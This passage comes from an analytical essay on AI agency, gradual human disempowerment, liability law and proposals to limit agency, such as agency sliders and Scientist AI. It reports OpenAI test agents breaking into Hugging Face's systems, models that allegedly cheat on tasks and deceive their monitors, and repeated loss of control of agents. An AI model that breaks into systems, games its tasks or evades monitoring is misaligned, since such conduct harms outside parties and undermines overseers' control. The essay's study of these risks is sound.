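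There is no good evidence that the agents wanted power for its own sake. The agent that handed out hundreds of assignments had hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its test. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, even though the group had by then gained extensive access to a real company. An agent that valued control for its own sake would have had a strong reason to stay.

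The Hugging Face attack also gives little support to Harari's claim that AI agents have acquired a will to survive. Several agents volunteered for experiments that they knew might end their runs permanently. When they hesitated, they mostly wrote about losing the rest of their budget or their chance of passing.

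## Can people lose power to systems that are not agents?

People could lose power to AI systems by handing over one decision after another until they could no longer take back control. This could happen without break-ins like those OpenAI's agents carried out on computers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes the best-known case for this possibility.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and customs survive only if people pass them on. They expect AI to become a competitive alternative to people in almost all of these roles. A company or ministry may switch to AI for ordinary reasons, such as lower costs. But the less an institution depends on people, the less reason it has to look after them. People could lose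 power this way without any system seeking it, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if every system did what its designers intended.

### How a government could stop needing its citizens

Suppose a government raises 100 billion dollars a year, 70 billion from taxes on workers and 30 billion from taxes on company profits. If half the workforce went on strike for a year, the government would lose about 35 billion, so it would have a strong reason to negotiate, whatever its leaders think of the strikers.

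Companies then start replacing staff with AI, because those that don't can't match their rivals' prices. Wages shrink, profits grow, and the government taxes the profits. Some years later, the government raises 5 billion from workers and 95 billion from companies. The same strike would now cost it 2.5 billion and would hardly affect the companies.

Citizens also lose leverage when software replaces the people who carry out a ruler's orders. A ruler who wants to rig an election or fire on a crowd needs clerks and soldiers, who sometimes refuse. If software does the clerks' work, its lack of aims makes it dangerous, because it does exactly as instructed and nobody is left to refuse.

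Elections may continue, but ministers rely on AI to draft and explain laws, and fewer people understand those laws well enough to object. AI also produces much of the news and entertainment, which gives the state and companies new ways to influence opinion and may make it harder for citizens to organise. By the time most people want to undo these changes, the country may depend on AI for its income and defence, and undoing them would leave it poorer and weaker than its rivals.

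Oil is a partial comparison. Political scientists have long argued that governments with large oil revenues have less need to tax their citizens and so less reason to listen to them. The effect is not inevitable, since Norway has plenty of oil and a healthy democracy. But Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, so strong institutions seem to help if they come first.

Some of the systems in this story would be agents in the engineering sense, since running a company takes many steps, but none would need goals beyond the ones people gave them.

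### Dependence and loss of control

People already depend on many things they don't control, such as the electricity grid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence over important decisions and every realistic way of getting it back. Dependence or temporary delegation isn't enough. This is a sensible standard for a catastrophe, but it leaves out serious harm. Someone who spends ten years unable to challenge a wrong decision about her benefits has lost a great deal, even if a later government restores the right of appeal.

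*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. A patient under anaesthetic, for example, can't direct the surgeon's hand, but she chose the operation and can sue if it goes wrong. The paper also describes Bales's (2024) three kinds of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people; in incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want; and in disenfranchisement, they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Of the three, only domination clearly seems to require something like an agent.

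Even a system that only gives advice can gain influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that such a system "becomes an actor at the rate its user stops second-guessing it". If a user checks 90 per cent of a system's answers at first, and each answer makes her 5 per cent less likely to check the next, she checks only 7 per cent after 50 answers. If 2 per cent of the answers are wrong, the chance that she accepts a wrong one rises from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 54, although the system is no less accurate. A pre-release test for very harmful individual answers would miss this change, because it happens during use.

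### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people may stop earning wages, but he doubts that everyone would lose power. Some people would still own shares, land and computers, and would receive the income from them. Even if AI systems earned money, governments could tax it heavily and give the proceeds to people. Consumers would still decide which films and songs succeed. If developers had worked out how to make AI do what people intend, the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful advisers whether they were about to lose control.

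Davidson therefore guesses that, in a world where that technical problem has been solved, extreme concentration of power among people is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power. He describes his notes as very rough.

Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. In a world without wages, shareholders who lost their shares couldn't earn the money back, as workers who lose their savings can today. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, yet the King doesn't decide what it collects or how the government spends the money. A president who signs whatever AI systems recommend could end up in a similar position.

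The history of the monarchy also supports the other side, though. English kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his, and Parliament's supporters beheaded him in 1649. If today's leaders saw that they were losing power, they would probably fight to keep it too.

Davidson also objects that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, and that handing decisions to well-designed AI could be an improvement, because people are often selfish and incompetent. But he constructs a version of the argument that he found more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 companies compete to sell AI, and customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Truthful advisers exist, but fewer and fewer people want to listen to them. This is a good answer to his own point about advisers, because truthful advice doesn't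 help people who avoid it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that reinforce one another but hardly any that slow the process down. He cites the military historian Alex Roland's idea that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička thinks AI is likely to provoke major social conflict, which could redirect or reverse its development.

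He is right that the outcome isn't inevitable. But in the tax example, the strike failed because the government no longer needed the strikers, and anger wouldn't restore their bargaining power. Opposition would probably work better while people still have something to withhold, which weakens Davidson's case for waiting.

Ordinary politics is another possible defence. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new legal entity for AI agents, the A-corp. It considers the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, and answers that governments can redistribute the income, especially to people who lose their jobs, and that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. These are the right tools, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would keep working once governments no longer depended on citizens.

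### The people who own and direct the systems

If Davidson is right, company owners, executives and senior officials would gain the most. Margaryan similarly says that talk of powerful machines hides the people who control them. Jedlička describes a world in which a few corporations, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, control leading AI research with support from investors and government agencies.

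These people could gain power without planning to seize it, if they let competition continue and kept what they already owned while everyone else lost their wages and bargaining power. Drago and Laine call a related idea the "intelligence curse". Collins, in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, sums it up as the claim that states and companies won't care about people they don't need.

Someone who has lost her job and her influence can do far more about it if a billionaire is in control than if nobody is, though the loss itself may be much the same. If identifiable people hold the power, others can try to tax them, sue them, regulate their companies or vote them out. None of these remedies works against a process that nobody directs, unless somebody first becomes responsible for it.

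### Agency as something people ascribe

Timaite and Castelle think agency is a status that people give one another, and sometimes things, in social life, so it is a mistake to look for it inside a machine. They would ask when people start to treat an AI system as an agent, rather than whether it is one. They also consider it meaningless to say that AI systems have "increasing agency", as if agency were a quantity like weight.

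They draw on N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling behaviour, designing it for a purpose and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers whether others praise or blame the behaviour, and whether they think someone had a right or a duty to do it. The two may not belong to the same person or thing. A person who drives a car has both, but when a self-driving car crashes, people argue about whether the person behind the wheel or the manufacturer should be held accountable.

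Timaite and Castelle use these dimensions to compare six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six include controlling behaviour and designing it for a purpose. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any form of accountability, because he thought an agent might owe another agent a favour in return for help. Most of the other five place the agent in an environment.

The accountability half of this account is useful for thinking about blame, but less useful for predicting danger. Society can decide whom to hold to account for an AI system's actions, and measuring the system's weights can't settle that question. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have got into the same computers even if everyone had called them tools. The flexibility half covers whether a system plans ahead or works around obstacles. These are facts about what the system does, and they don't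 depend in the same way on how people respond to it.

### "The AI decided" as an excuse

Timaite and Castelle fear that a company could excuse itself by saying that the AI decided. If that excuse worked, the victim would be left with a claim against a machine that has no money and can't appear in court.

In California civil cases, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The rule comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025. The law firm Baker Botts writes that it took effect on 1 January 2026 and removed a defence that some developers had tried to use.

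The rule is narrow. Defendants can still present evidence about whether they caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether someone else was partly at fault. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences remained. The state's definition of AI, given in the same analysis, covers systems with different levels of autonomy, so a court doesn't have to decide how autonomous a system is before applying the rule.

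Suppose a company's coding agent deletes a customer's records and the customer sues for negligence. The court has to decide whether the company took ordinary care, for example by keeping backups and restricting what the agent could delete, and whether a lack of care caused the loss. The company might argue that the customer had ignored a warning and given the agent an administrator's password. The court can settle these questions without deciding whether the agent had beliefs, acted for reasons or met Butlin's conditions.

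Foreseeability could become a loophole, because the less predictable a system is, the easier it may be for a company to argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. But a company that releases a system it knows to be unpredictable can foresee that something may go wrong, even if it can't say what. How specifically courts require a company to have been able to foresee the harm will probably matter more than any definition of "agent".

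### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports his allegations that the company misled the public and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. According to his complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. According to passages quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it answered subpoenas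 mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

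Bonta's claims rest on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't create a claim of its own. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer separately, but for a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its practices may matter more.

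In a passage of the complaint that Boone quotes, Bonta writes that OpenAI's models "cheat on tasks", try to deceive their monitors and carry out cyberattacks. He treats this behaviour as evidence against OpenAI, because the company built and tested the models. Describing a system as an agent can therefore make its maker look more responsible for what it does.

Florida's attorney general instead treats ChatGPT as a product subject to liability in the first suit by an American state against OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. He also sues OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, and alleges that the chatbot gives minors dangerous content and encourages dependency. Although one state emphasises what the agents did and the other calls the system a defective product, both claim that it is a public nuisance and want to hold the company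 responsible.

### Building systems with less agency

Liability gives companies a reason to control their agents. Some researchers would rather limit how much of an agent a system can be.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) describes two intended uses: helping with research and protecting people against misaligned agents. To protect people, software could use the Scientist AI to estimate how likely an agent's next action was to cause serious harm, and block the action if the probability was above, say, 1 per cent.

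Boddy and Joseph expect companies to keep building agents anyway, so they want to measure agency and regulate it directly. They divide agency into three parts. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance. Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal after its first attempts fail. They consider all three separate from intelligence, so a very capable system could score low on them.

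To measure persistence, for example, researchers would record a network's internal activity in many scenarios that do or don't involve it, then train a simple program, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The probe gives them a direction in the activity, a list of numbers that they can add to the activity or subtract from it while the system is running:

new activity = old activity + α × direction

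The number α (alpha) sets the strength of the effect. A positive value should make the system more persistent and a negative one less so, and software would keep adjusting α until a second probe gave the desired reading. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". A system that ran critical infrastructure might be set to high persistence but low independence, so that it worked reliably and still asked before doing anything unusual.

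Regulators could then require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, and ban systems above a certain level of agency. Insurers could charge more for systems with more agency. This would be more precise than a rule covering everything a company calls an agent. Timaite and Castelle would object that the probes measure certain tendencies of a network and not agency, but a regulator could use a measurement of persistence even if it isn't called agency.

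The larger uncertainty is whether the sliders would work, because Boddy and Joseph's plan still needs testing. In the grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues, simple edits to a model's internal activity didn't reliably change its moves. Some of a system's independence also comes from its harness, so a company could set the independence slider low and then have the harness approve every request for permission.

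The harness is a problem for Scientist AI too, because it could turn the system into an agent. V-JEPA 2's predictor had no preference among outcomes, but it guided a robot arm once engineers added a goal and a planner. Similarly, someone could write a short program that lists a hundred possible actions, uses a Scientist AI's predictions to choose the one most likely to raise a company's profits, carries it out and repeats the process. Better predictions would make the resulting agent more capable.

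A supporter can reply that the predictor still has no aim of its own, so the pursuit of profit stops if somebody removes the loop. Identifiable people also add the loop deliberately, and a law could prohibit this or a company could prevent it by keeping the weights private. A predictor that could be misused might still be worth having as a check on the agents that others build.

This is a reasonable defence of the design, but it makes safety depend on who controls the predictor and whether they add the loop. Competition would give them a strong reason to add it. A loop can also form without extra software. If an official asks a Scientist AI which policy will work best and carries out every answer without checking it, she takes the place of the harness.
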